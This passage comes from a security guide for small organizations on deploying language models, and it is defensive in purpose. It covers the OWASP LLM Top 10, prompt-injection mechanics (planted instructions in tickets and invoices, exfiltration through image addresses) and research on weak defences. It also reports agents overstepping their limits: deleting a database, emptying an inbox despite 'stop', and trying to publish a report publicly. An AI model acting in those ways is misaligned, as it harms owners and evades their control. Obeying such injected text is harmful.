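| 3 (6) | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs | Mostly the deployer |
| 4 (3) | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component from another company is unsafe | Supplier |
| 5 (4) | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants bad material in the data that shapes the model | Supplier |
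| 6 (10) | Unbounded consumption | Excessive use runs up a bill or stops the service | Shared |
| 7 (9) | Misinformation | The model produces false but believable output | Shared |
| 8 (7) | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract the system prompt or other hidden instructions | Shared |
| 9 (8) | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that finds relevant documents has flaws | Supplier |
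| 10 (5) | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Supplier |

A small deployer can do little about the four supplier risks except ask questions before it buys. The most important question for the charity is how its supplier keeps case notes separate from other customers' files in the document index. According to SC Media, when several customers share an index, an attacker may be able to infer the contents of another customer's documents even if the login system works. A shop that builds its own chatbot has to handle most of the supplier's risks itself.

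The deployer's part in handling the shared risks is often simple. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover everything in the hidden context, so a shop that writes its own system prompt should leave out passwords and private discount codes. The 2026 edition is more useful than ETSI's standard on unbounded consumption because it recommends spending caps and mentions stolen credentials, which caused the large Gemini bills.

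Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes excessive agency's rise as the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption rose further. *Why Read the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 Now?* (2026), a Japanese column by the IT company NTT Data Intellilink, reports that the text of the excessive agency entry barely changed. The column concludes that a danger people had already described has begun to appear in practice.

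Excessive agency also makes prompt injection more damaging. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker writes instructions in a feedback form or support ticket. A model working for an employee later reads the text and acts on it with the employee's access, which the attacker lacks. At the online shop, a staff assistant that summarises feedback could leak customer records this way, but only if it could open those records and send them somewhere.

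OWASP's central advice is to design the system so that when someone fools the model, "nothing important breaks". This suits small deployers because they cannot make a model harder to fool but can often reduce what it can access.

Larry Maccherone, a software executive whom ReversingLabs interviewed, disagrees. He argues that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own faults, and he would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That may work for a company with engineers watching its software, but it would not help the bookkeeping firm much, because a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover by the time anyone detects it.

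### How OWASP made the ranking

OWASP based earlier editions entirely on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to sort the records into categories. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to categorise.

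The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. OWASP's leaders wanted the list to remain a consensus and worried that one unusual year of data could override the experience of hundreds of people. The data could still move an entry when it differed sharply from the vote.

OWASP presumably did not just average the two rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on the data alone, so its weighted average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. The vote and the data agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it came second in both, its average rank would be 2, which would have put it first overall. A method based on scores rather than ranks could have kept prompt injection first if it won the vote by a wide margin.

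The people behind the list also have commercial interests. Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*). According to OWASP, the project's new sponsors include F5 and WitnessAI, which sell security products. These interests could bias the list towards risks that such products address. However, the list's main advice is to give models fewer permissions, which an organization can often do without buying anything.

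### Prompt injection and the missing incidents

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to good defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its argument that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible for large companies, but it doesn't explain why sensitive information disclosure ranks high in the data, even though security teams also work hard to prevent data leaks. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

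The low count could instead come from how people record and classify incidents. A vulnerability database lists flaws in software products, usually so that users can install a corrected version. If a forged invoice tricks a bookkeeping firm's agent into paying a thief, the firm might tell its bank and the police, but there may be no product flaw to list.

The best available test is *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 295 security advisories that mentioned language-model software and were published on the code-sharing site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. Two of them read a random sample of 100 advisories and assigned each to one or more categories from the 2025 Top 10.

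| Category in the 2025 Top 10 | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Shifat and colleagues conclude that an advisory's structured fields describe the defect in the code but not the model's role in exploiting it. For example, an advisory may record that a program ran a command it should have blocked, but not that a manipulated model supplied it.

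Their results also show that prompt injection appears in a vulnerability database when people look for it. It ranked third in their sample but outside the top ten in OWASP's data. One possible reason is that it often occurs with other faults. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, 10 also involved excessive agency, and a classifier that records the damage instead of its cause would put many of these in that category.

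The two datasets differ, and 100 advisories about open-source software is a small sample, but the way cases are recorded and classified probably explains at least as much of the low count as good defence does. Neither explanation makes the count reassuring for a small deployer. If good defence keeps the count low, an organization without a security team is more exposed than one would infer from it. If the records are incomplete, the count is a poor measure of anyone's exposure.

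### Misinformation and what counts as an incident

Practitioners, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the data. This was the widest gap on the list, and misinformation finished seventh. Invicti attributes the gap to the growing use of agents, which can act on a wrong answer. It says many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past.

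Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in their 100 advisories, so most of OWASP's misinformation cases probably came from the database of AI harms. If so, misinformation's rank depends heavily on how many records OWASP took from each kind of database. A larger share of harm reports would raise its rank even if the actual risk had not changed.

The word "incident" can also cover more than real breaches. A similar public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, accepts published software flaws and researchers' demonstrations. Some of OWASP's records come from vulnerability databases, which can list a flaw before anyone has exploited it. ReversingLabs quotes Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, as saying that OWASP's incident data shows what has caused real-world harm, but that claim is too strong for these records.

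The security company Mend.io goes further in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, arguing that the incident record shows the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A count of incidents cannot support that claim, because it does not measure what each one cost. Mend.io also observes, more convincingly, that people who work in security tend to think first of attackers, which may be why they ranked misinformation so low.

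Many small deployers should rank misinformation much higher than seventh. The chatbots in the Air Canada and Aesthetify cases failed without being hacked, and wrong answers are the largest source of the online shop's estimated losses. The bookkeeping firm should still put excessive agency first, and the charity should put sensitive information disclosure first. OWASP's ranking combines the experience of organizations of every kind, so it can help an owner notice a risk but is a poor guide to the order in which a particular organization should address them.

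### The agent list and the standards

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that OWASP updates this list and the LLM list on different schedules and intends people to use them together. The LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that can use tools, retain information from earlier sessions and trigger further events.

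Mend.io suggests deciding which list applies to a system by asking whether it can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and what it can change. The bookkeeping firm's agent can change bank balances, so the firm needs both lists. The shop's chatbot calls a tool to look up parcels but changes nothing, so the LLM list is probably enough. The charity's assistant also needs only the LLM list unless someone connects it to email or lets it edit case files.

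The agent list includes attacks that redirect an agent's goal, misuse of its tools, and abuse of the accounts it can log in to. It also covers the trust people place in agents, which is especially relevant to the bookkeeping firm. Requiring human approval is not enough to prevent fraudulent payments, because an employee who approves 50 correct payments in a row may stop reading them and approve a fraudulent fifty-first.

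OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard contains requirements that a tester can check one by one, unlike either list. It has three levels, so that a low-risk system needs fewer checks than a critical one. It is a better basis for a contract than the Top 10 because a supplier can state which level it meets and provide the results. Many of the requirements concern training data, model development and software design, which a small deployer cannot inspect or change. The bookkeeping firm could reasonably ask its supplier for an assessment against the standard, but it would gain little from commissioning one itself.

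OWASP also announced in September 2026 that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard covers enforcement while an agent is running, such as checking an action against a set of rules before the agent carries it out. Such a check could stop a payment above a fixed limit even if an attacker had fooled the model. WitnessAI's chief executive praised the standard in OWASP's announcement, but his company has an interest in selling such controls. The standard will help small deployers mainly if suppliers build it into their products and leave simple settings, such as the payment limit, to the customer.

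OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate project, offers 384 pages of free guidance. OWASP credits it with shaping the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act, so its advice may reach small firms through the standards their suppliers follow.

### Risks outside the lists

The Top 10 covers four of the five failure classes reasonably well, but it has no entry for unfair or unreviewed decisions about people. An employer could deal with all ten risks and still use a model that rejects older applicants. Infosecurity Magazine's summary mentions bias only as a possible result of prompt injection and as a cause of misinformation.

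The list also gives little help with legal duties. An appendix links the ten risks to nine other frameworks and classifications, all technical or voluntary. The ten risks don't include failing to tell customers that they are talking to AI or failing to report a data breach on time. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also gives deployers little help with these duties. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours when someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, but Constantin points out that it governs products and not how an organization deploys an agent. The bookkeeping firm would have no duty under the act to report misuse of its agent, though its supplier might have to report an underlying flaw.

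A chatbot that works as designed can still harm children and people in distress. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down its chatbot after the chatbot gave users weight-loss tips. Such tips involve no breach of security and might be acceptable on a gym's website. A charity planning a public chatbot would need to consider who might use it and when a person should take over, but the Top 10 has no entry on either.

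The list covers cost only as a harm that an attacker can inflict. OWASP suggests introducing some of its remedies in tiers, which helps a firm decide where to start. But the ranking reflects how serious practitioners consider each risk and how often it occurs, not the money or effort needed to fix it. Removing an agent's permission to release payments might take a few minutes, while a thorough test of a chatbot's resistance to prompt injection could require a specialist. An owner with one free afternoon should probably begin by removing the permission, even though prompt injection ranks higher.

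## Limiting, testing and monitoring a deployed system

An owner who removes an agent's permission to release payments relies on ordinary software instead of the model's judgement. This is usually safer, because nobody has found a dependable way to stop a model from following instructions hidden in the text it reads.

### Why models obey the wrong text

Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a website form, and the database runs it. Developers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

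Language models have no equivalent safeguard, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark an invoice as data or train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions, but these measures only reduce the chance that an attack works. David C thinks developers may never eliminate the problem.

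### How well filters and training hold up

Defences often perform much better in their developers' tests than against a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For most of the 12, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

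*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it prevented any leak in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, and code that easily detects a known password would struggle to detect a paraphrased case note.

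*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, most of them older or cheaper, on computing tasks with hidden instructions planted in files and other material. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. Guard models, which screen text for attacks, gave limited protection. Stricter instructions to the agent reduced the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% in one set of tests, but sometimes interfered with the agent's real work. Such instructions are free, so a deployer that can edit the system prompt may as well add them, although Nasr and colleagues defeated defences of this kind too.

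Some recent models resist indirect prompt injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would, so these rates probably overstate the everyday danger. But even 0.5% is one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker can easily send 200 emails.

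Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the best published result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its programming agent, Claude Code, while an automatic safety check was on. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check. This is progress, though the testers developed their attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

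A small deployer still cannot rely on such figures for safety. Its supplier may use a cheaper model or replace the model without warning, and the deployer cannot measure the new model's resistance. A payment limit set at the bank works the same way regardless of which model runs the agent or who wrote the invoice. Limits outside the model should therefore come first, with filters and better models as additional protection. David C suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the organization cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

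### Keeping data out

Keeping personal details out of a system prevents it from leaking them. Own Your Online's *How to manage data security when using AI*, a New Zealand government guide, advises businesses to define what staff may not upload and to remove or change personal details in anything they do upload. A charity worker who wants help wording a letter can write "the client" and leave out the address. Removing names is not always enough, because a neighbour could still identify a family from a mention of triplets and a house fire last month.

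The charity bought its assistant to work with case notes, so it cannot exclude them all. But it can connect the assistant only to the folder of open cases, leaving out closed cases, staff records and accounts. An assistant that searches shared folders can often find every file its user is allowed to open, including some that nobody remembers sharing. A worker with ordinary access can quickly check for this by asking the assistant what colleagues earn.

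### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access their task requires. An agent should have its own account instead of the owner's login, read-only access to anything it doesn't need to change, and no permission to delete. Both ETSI's standard and the OWASP list call for this.

Telling an agent to be careful is no substitute for limiting what it can do. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database despite his instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

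Agents also try another method when one fails. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt, but without access to outside sites, Claude could not have made it. Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Permissions therefore need to be limited to what each task requires, since broad permissions allow many unwanted actions.

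David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Anyone can email an invoice to the bookkeeping firm, but a stranger cannot change a supplier's bank details or release a payment, so the agent should not be able to do either while it reads invoices. It can copy the amount and invoice number into a draft, and the payment software can take the bank details from a list that only staff can edit. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent much of the work that vendors sell agents to do, but it is a sensible starting point wherever money is involved.

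### Separating private data, strangers' text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three features in one system: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a means of sending information out. With all three, an attacker can use that text to instruct the model to find the private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

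| Organization | Private data | Text from strangers | Way out | What to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Case notes | Emails copied into the notes | Web browsing or email, if switched on | Browsing and email |
| Online shop | Customers' orders | Customers' messages | The chatbot's own replies | Access to other customers' orders |
| Bookkeeping firm | Clients' ledgers | Invoices | Emails and payments | Email, and payments to accounts not on the approved list |

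The shop cannot remove its chatbot's replies, so it has to restrict the data the model receives. The software should check the order number and postcode before it passes an order to the model. If the software gives the model every order and tells it to reveal only the right one, a persuasive customer may get the others.

It is easy to miss some of the ways a system can send data out. For example, if a chat window loads images from outside web addresses, an attacker can have the model put private data in an image's address, and loading the image sends that data out. An owner should ask the supplier whether the product can open links or load outside images, and have both switched off if nobody needs them.

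Willison's warning is about stolen data. A forged invoice can cause a wrong payment even if the agent reveals no data, so the bookkeeping firm also needs limits on what the agent pays.

### How human approval wears down

An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's decision. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing products share a basic design in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents the relevant information and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. An outsider can then check the record.

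People who have to approve everything soon stop checking carefully. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing approval prompts with its own check. The decline within a session should still seriously concern anyone who approves payments in long batches.

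The participants in Yan's study were more like the staff of a small office, because none of the 113 worked in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since 88% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

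Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked fewer of the unrequested actions than people who decided case by case. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. If a firm already knows its agent should never add a new payee, a fixed "never" rule protects it better than a request for approval each time.

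Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects. The agents' code may have improved over the seven months studied, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

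Approval prompts can also be too vague for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

This suggests asking for approval rarely and showing the approver the facts that matter. For the bookkeeping firm, these are the payee, the amount and whether the bank details match the last payment. They should come from the payment software, not from the agent's summary, which can hide an attack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, thousands of successful attacks met a requirement to leave no sign of themselves in the agent's final message.

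*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. It is a position paper drawing on decades of research into automation, so it does not show how much these remedies would help a firm of eight. The firm can test them by adding one altered invoice to the queue each month and recording whether the approver catches it. An automatic check like Anthropic's is useful as a second review, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

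### What an agent can lose overnight

If the firm approves only large payments, it has to limit what the agent can lose through small ones. The most that can go wrong before anyone notices is:

largest unapproved payment × payments per hour × hours unnoticed

Suppose the agent may pay up to €200 without approval and can make ten payments an hour. If something goes wrong when the office closes at 5 p.m. and nobody notices until 9 a.m., 16 hours later, the firm could lose 200 × 10 × 16 = €32,000. Over a weekend, from Friday evening to Monday morning, it could lose €128,000.

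A daily cap of €1,000 limits the overnight loss to €1,000. The cap should cover any 24-hour period, because one that resets at midnight would let the agent pay €1,000 before midnight and another €1,000 after. It also has to cover all the firm's clients together, because with a separate €1,000 cap for each of 30 clients, the firm could still lose €30,000 in a night.

The approval threshold limits losses much less than the cap does. Halving it to €100 would still leave €16,000 exposed, and would give the approver more payments to read. An attacker who knows the threshold can also split a large theft into payments that fall below it, but the cap would still limit their total.

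The firm can base the cap on how much it normally pays out each day in payments below €200. When the agent reaches the cap, the remaining payments wait for a person to approve them. The bank or the payment software, not the system prompt, has to enforce the cap. If neither offers a cap, the agent should prepare payments but not release them.

### Spending caps and keys

The same calculation applies to the bill for the model. A shop that normally pays $40 a month could set a hard cap of $120. This leaves room for a busy month and would reduce a loss like the Brazilian tyre shop's from thousands of dollars to about $120. The loss may be slightly higher if the vendor records usage with a delay.

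With a cap on the whole account, one person sending thousands of messages can use up the month's allowance and shut the chatbot down for everyone. A limit on messages per visitor makes this harder. When the chatbot stops, the page should show customers an email address or phone number instead of an error.

The developer should keep the key on a server, not in a web page as the tyre shop did. The server receives the customer's question, adds the key and forwards the request to the vendor. An owner who knows the first few characters of the key can check whether it is exposed by opening the website, choosing the browser's option to view the page's source and searching for them. A match means the key is public, but finding nothing does not prove it is safe, because some pages load further files that could contain the key. The developer should confirm in writing where the key is stored.

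The owner should restrict each key to one service and give each system its own key. If a key is stolen, the owner can then see from the bill which system it belongs to and cancel it without stopping the others. Staff should keep keys in a password manager, never in an email or shared document, and replace them when anyone who knew them leaves.

### Building a test set from real questions

The limits described so far don't stop a chatbot from telling an honest customer the wrong returns period. The shop has to test the chatbot's answers to find such errors.

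A shop's inbox is the best source of test questions for its chatbot. The owner can pick 100 recent customer messages at random, remove the names and write down the correct answer to each from the shop's terms. It helps to write these answers before reading the chatbot's replies, because a fluent wrong answer is easy to accept. If the right response is to hand the customer over to a person, a handover counts as a pass.

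The owner should then add questions where a mistake would be expensive, and leading questions like those that misled Aesthetify's chatbot. These should go in a separate list, because only the randomly chosen questions can be used to estimate how often real customers get a bad answer.

The owner should ask each important question several times and in different words, as customers will. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. The gap may be smaller for a shop's ordinary questions, because the questions in the study came from families in which at least one model had made a mistake.

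Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in that study. This matters more to the bookkeeping firm than to the shop, because some of the firm's invoices arrive as scans or photographs. The firm should test its agent on crooked and faint images as well as on clean files.

Limits outside the model are much quicker to test. The firm can use a test account to have the agent attempt a payment of €201, a payment to an unlisted account and enough small payments to exceed the cap. Ordinary software applies a rule the same way each time, so one or two attempts at each are usually enough, as long as the firm repeats them whenever the settings change.

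### What a clean test shows

Suppose the shop tests 300 questions and finds no wrong answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a result called the rule of three shows how far above. If the chatbot fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

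(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean tests, the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, 2,000 conversations could still include about 20 bad answers.

| Tests without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Bad answers in 2,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
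| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

These are upper limits, and the real figures may be far lower. If the owner finds one wrong answer in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. After correcting that answer, the owner needs new questions to make a new estimate. Rerunning the same 300 would not bring the limit back to 1%, because the chatbot has now been adjusted to pass them.

The rule assumes that the tests resemble what customers will ask and that each test adds new information. Asking thirty questions ten times each provides less evidence than asking 300 different questions. The estimate also stops being valid when the model or the returns policy changes, and it counts a slightly wrong delivery date and a disclosed address as equal failures.

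The rule of three is most misleading for attacks because an attacker, unlike an ordinary customer, searches for one message that works and then sends it repeatedly. By this rule, Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts would suggest a success rate below about 0.4%. But these were 72 scenarios tried ten times each, and counting only the scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Even that is a poor guide to the success rate of someone who designs a new attack for the model. Nasr and colleagues found this problem with defences that had passed fixed tests. A small deployer can try a few injections to find gross weaknesses, but if they all fail, that is no reason to relax the limits on payments or data.

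### Logs, samples and repeat tests

Testing before launch can't cover everything customers will ask, so somebody has to monitor the system after launch, which requires logs. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because an attacker often needs several tries. The shop's supplier will probably hold the logs, so the shop should check that it can read and export them. Logs contain customers' personal data, so the shop should restrict who can open them and set a date for deleting them.

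Nobody at a 20-person shop will read every conversation, but reading 20 chosen at random each week is more realistic. If 5% of conversations contain a bad answer, a weekly sample has a 64% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 1%, the chance is only 18% in one week but 93% over three months. Random sampling therefore finds common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. The owner can also read every conversation that led to a complaint and search the rest for words such as "refund" and "guarantee".

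For a better check, someone at the bookkeeping firm can compare the bank's list of payments with the approved invoices each morning, without relying on anything the agent wrote. This also shortens the time a fault can go unnoticed, at least on working days.

The owner should run the test set again after any change to the model, the system prompt or the documents the chatbot uses, and perhaps monthly in case the supplier made an unannounced change. The owner should also check the settings, because suppliers can change the defaults. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including the Team plan, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most of its apps. Users who had already chosen a default kept it, but an organization that relied on the old approval prompts without having chosen them as its default could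 find that they no longer appeared.

Own Your Online's *Help manage security risks when using AI* recommends checking critical tasks in real time and others on a schedule. For a small organization, scheduled checks work best when a named person does them, prompted by a recurring calendar entry, and writes a dated note of what they found each time.

### Switching off, and the incident plan

People hesitate to switch off a system that the whole office uses, particularly if they are junior or unsure what happened. A written rule for when to switch it off removes much of that hesitation. The shop might switch off its chatbot after any reply that reveals another customer's details, or after two wrong answers about refunds in a week. The bookkeeping firm should switch off its system after a single payment to an unlisted account. Any member of staff should be able to act on the rule without asking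 permission.

They also need to know how to stop the system. Typing "stop" to the agent is unreliable, as the researcher whose inbox was being emptied discovered. The firm should cancel the agent's access at the bank, and the shop should remove the chat window from its website or have the supplier disable it. Someone should try this once before launch and time it.

The rest fits on one page. The bookkeeping firm's plan might read:

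1. Cancel the agent's bank access and its key. The steps and the login's location are written here.
2. Phone the bank's fraud line and ask it to stop or recall the payments. Do this before investigating, because the chance of recovery falls quickly.
3. Save the logs, the invoice or email involved and the list of payments. Do not delete the agent's account, which may hold the only record.
4. Phone the supplier's emergency contact. Ask whether other customers are affected and whether the fault is still open.
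5. List whose money and whose data are involved, and write down the time of discovery. If personal data has leaked, the 72-hour limit for notifying the regulator may already be running.
6. Tell the affected clients what happened and what the firm is doing about it. One named person does this, and a deputy covers holidays.
7. Make payments by hand until the firm has found the cause, changed a limit or setting, and repeated its tests. The owner decides when to restart and signs the page.

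Own Your Online also advises businesses to understand how their vendor would notify them of a security incident. The plan should list the address where the vendor sends these notices, and at least two people should read the messages sent there. A printed copy of the plan is useful because the firm may need it after locking itself out of its email.

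## What insurers exclude, cover and ask for

Limits and tests reduce losses but do not eliminate them, and it is often unclear whether the organization's insurance would pay for the rest. Most small firms hold several policies, and insurers wrote much of their wording before language models were in common use.

### Ordinary policies and the five failure classes

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or causes "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, some invasions of privacy and copyright infringement in advertisements. Small American firms often buy it with property cover in a package called a businessowners policy. Professional liability insurance, known in Britain as professional indemnity, pays when mistakes in a firm's work cost a client money. Cyber insurance covers break-ins and data breaches, crime insurance covers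 theft and some frauds, and employment practices insurance covers claims by workers and job applicants.

The table shows how these policies might apply to a language model's failures, though policy wording differs between insurers. It draws mainly on reviews by two law firms, Fenwick (*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*) and Ropes & Gray.

| Failure | Policy most likely to pay | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
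| False or harmful statements | Professional liability for a client's financial loss, general liability for injury or defamation | A shop may have no professional liability policy, and cyber insurance rarely applies because nobody broke in |
| Disclosure of data | Cyber | The cyber cover inside a businessowners policy is minimal |
| Mistaken or unauthorized actions | Professional liability, or crime insurance if there was a thief | Older wording assumes that a person made the decision |
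| Runaway or stolen usage | Cyber, if someone stole a key | The policy may cover the break-in but not what the thief did next, and an agent stuck in a loop involves no break-in |
| Unfair decisions about people | Employment practices, for workers and applicants | Some insurers now exclude AI from these policies |

Cover also depends on how the claimant describes the loss. If the charity's assistant puts one client's details into another client's letter, the first client could sue over a data breach or over careless work. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy independently, so two policies can both fail to cover the same claim.

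Insurance would not help with most wrong answers. Air Canada had to pay C$812, which is less than the deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder bears) on many policies. Insurance is more useful for rare losses that could close the organization.

An insurer may have to pay for a loss caused by AI even if the policy doesn't mention AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) argues that many AI losses are traditional risks involving new technology, and that existing policies should cover them. A business that assumes it has no cover may give up money it is owed, so the owner should report a serious loss to every insurer whose policy might apply.

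### The three standard exclusions

An AI exclusion removes coverage for AI-related losses from an ordinary policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard wording that American insurers can adopt. According to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, ISO's forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three ISO exclusions for generative AI.

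| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. ISO defines this as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big “I”, an American association of insurance agents. That definition includes a customer chatbot. The law firm Lathrop GPM says the exclusions apply whether the business built the tool or bought it.

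The phrase "arising out of" is broad because AI need not be the main cause of the harm. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. The exclusion could still apply to a later claim over that job. The insurance broker Gallagher warns that an insurer may refuse a claim even if staff reviewed and approved the AI's work.

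Suppose the online shop's chatbot tells a customer that a heater is safe to use in a bathroom, and the customer is hurt. An ordinary general liability policy would probably pay for the shop's defence and any damages. The insurer could refuse to pay for either if CG 40 47 were attached. CG 40 48 is narrower and would leave this claim covered, so a shop that cannot get an exclusion removed could ask for that form instead.

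Jones Day points out that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to write them clearly, which gives policyholders some counterarguments. It advises businesses to negotiate to have "arising out of" removed from the clause or an exception added for incidental use of AI. A 20-person organization has little power to change a standard form, although its broker may find an insurer that doesn't use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that no leading court case yet shows how judges will read these exclusions.

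None of the three forms would have affected a claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada, because general liability insurance does not normally cover a customer's purely financial loss. The bookkeeping firm faces a greater risk from an exclusion in its professional liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for this and other types of policy. The exclusion's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so a spam filter could count as AI.

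Berkley's clause also applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", and to a policyholder's failure to recognise content that someone else made with AI. If a thief forged an invoice with a chatbot and a bookkeeper paid it, the insurer might argue that the exclusion applied even though the firm had used no AI.

### How widespread the exclusions are

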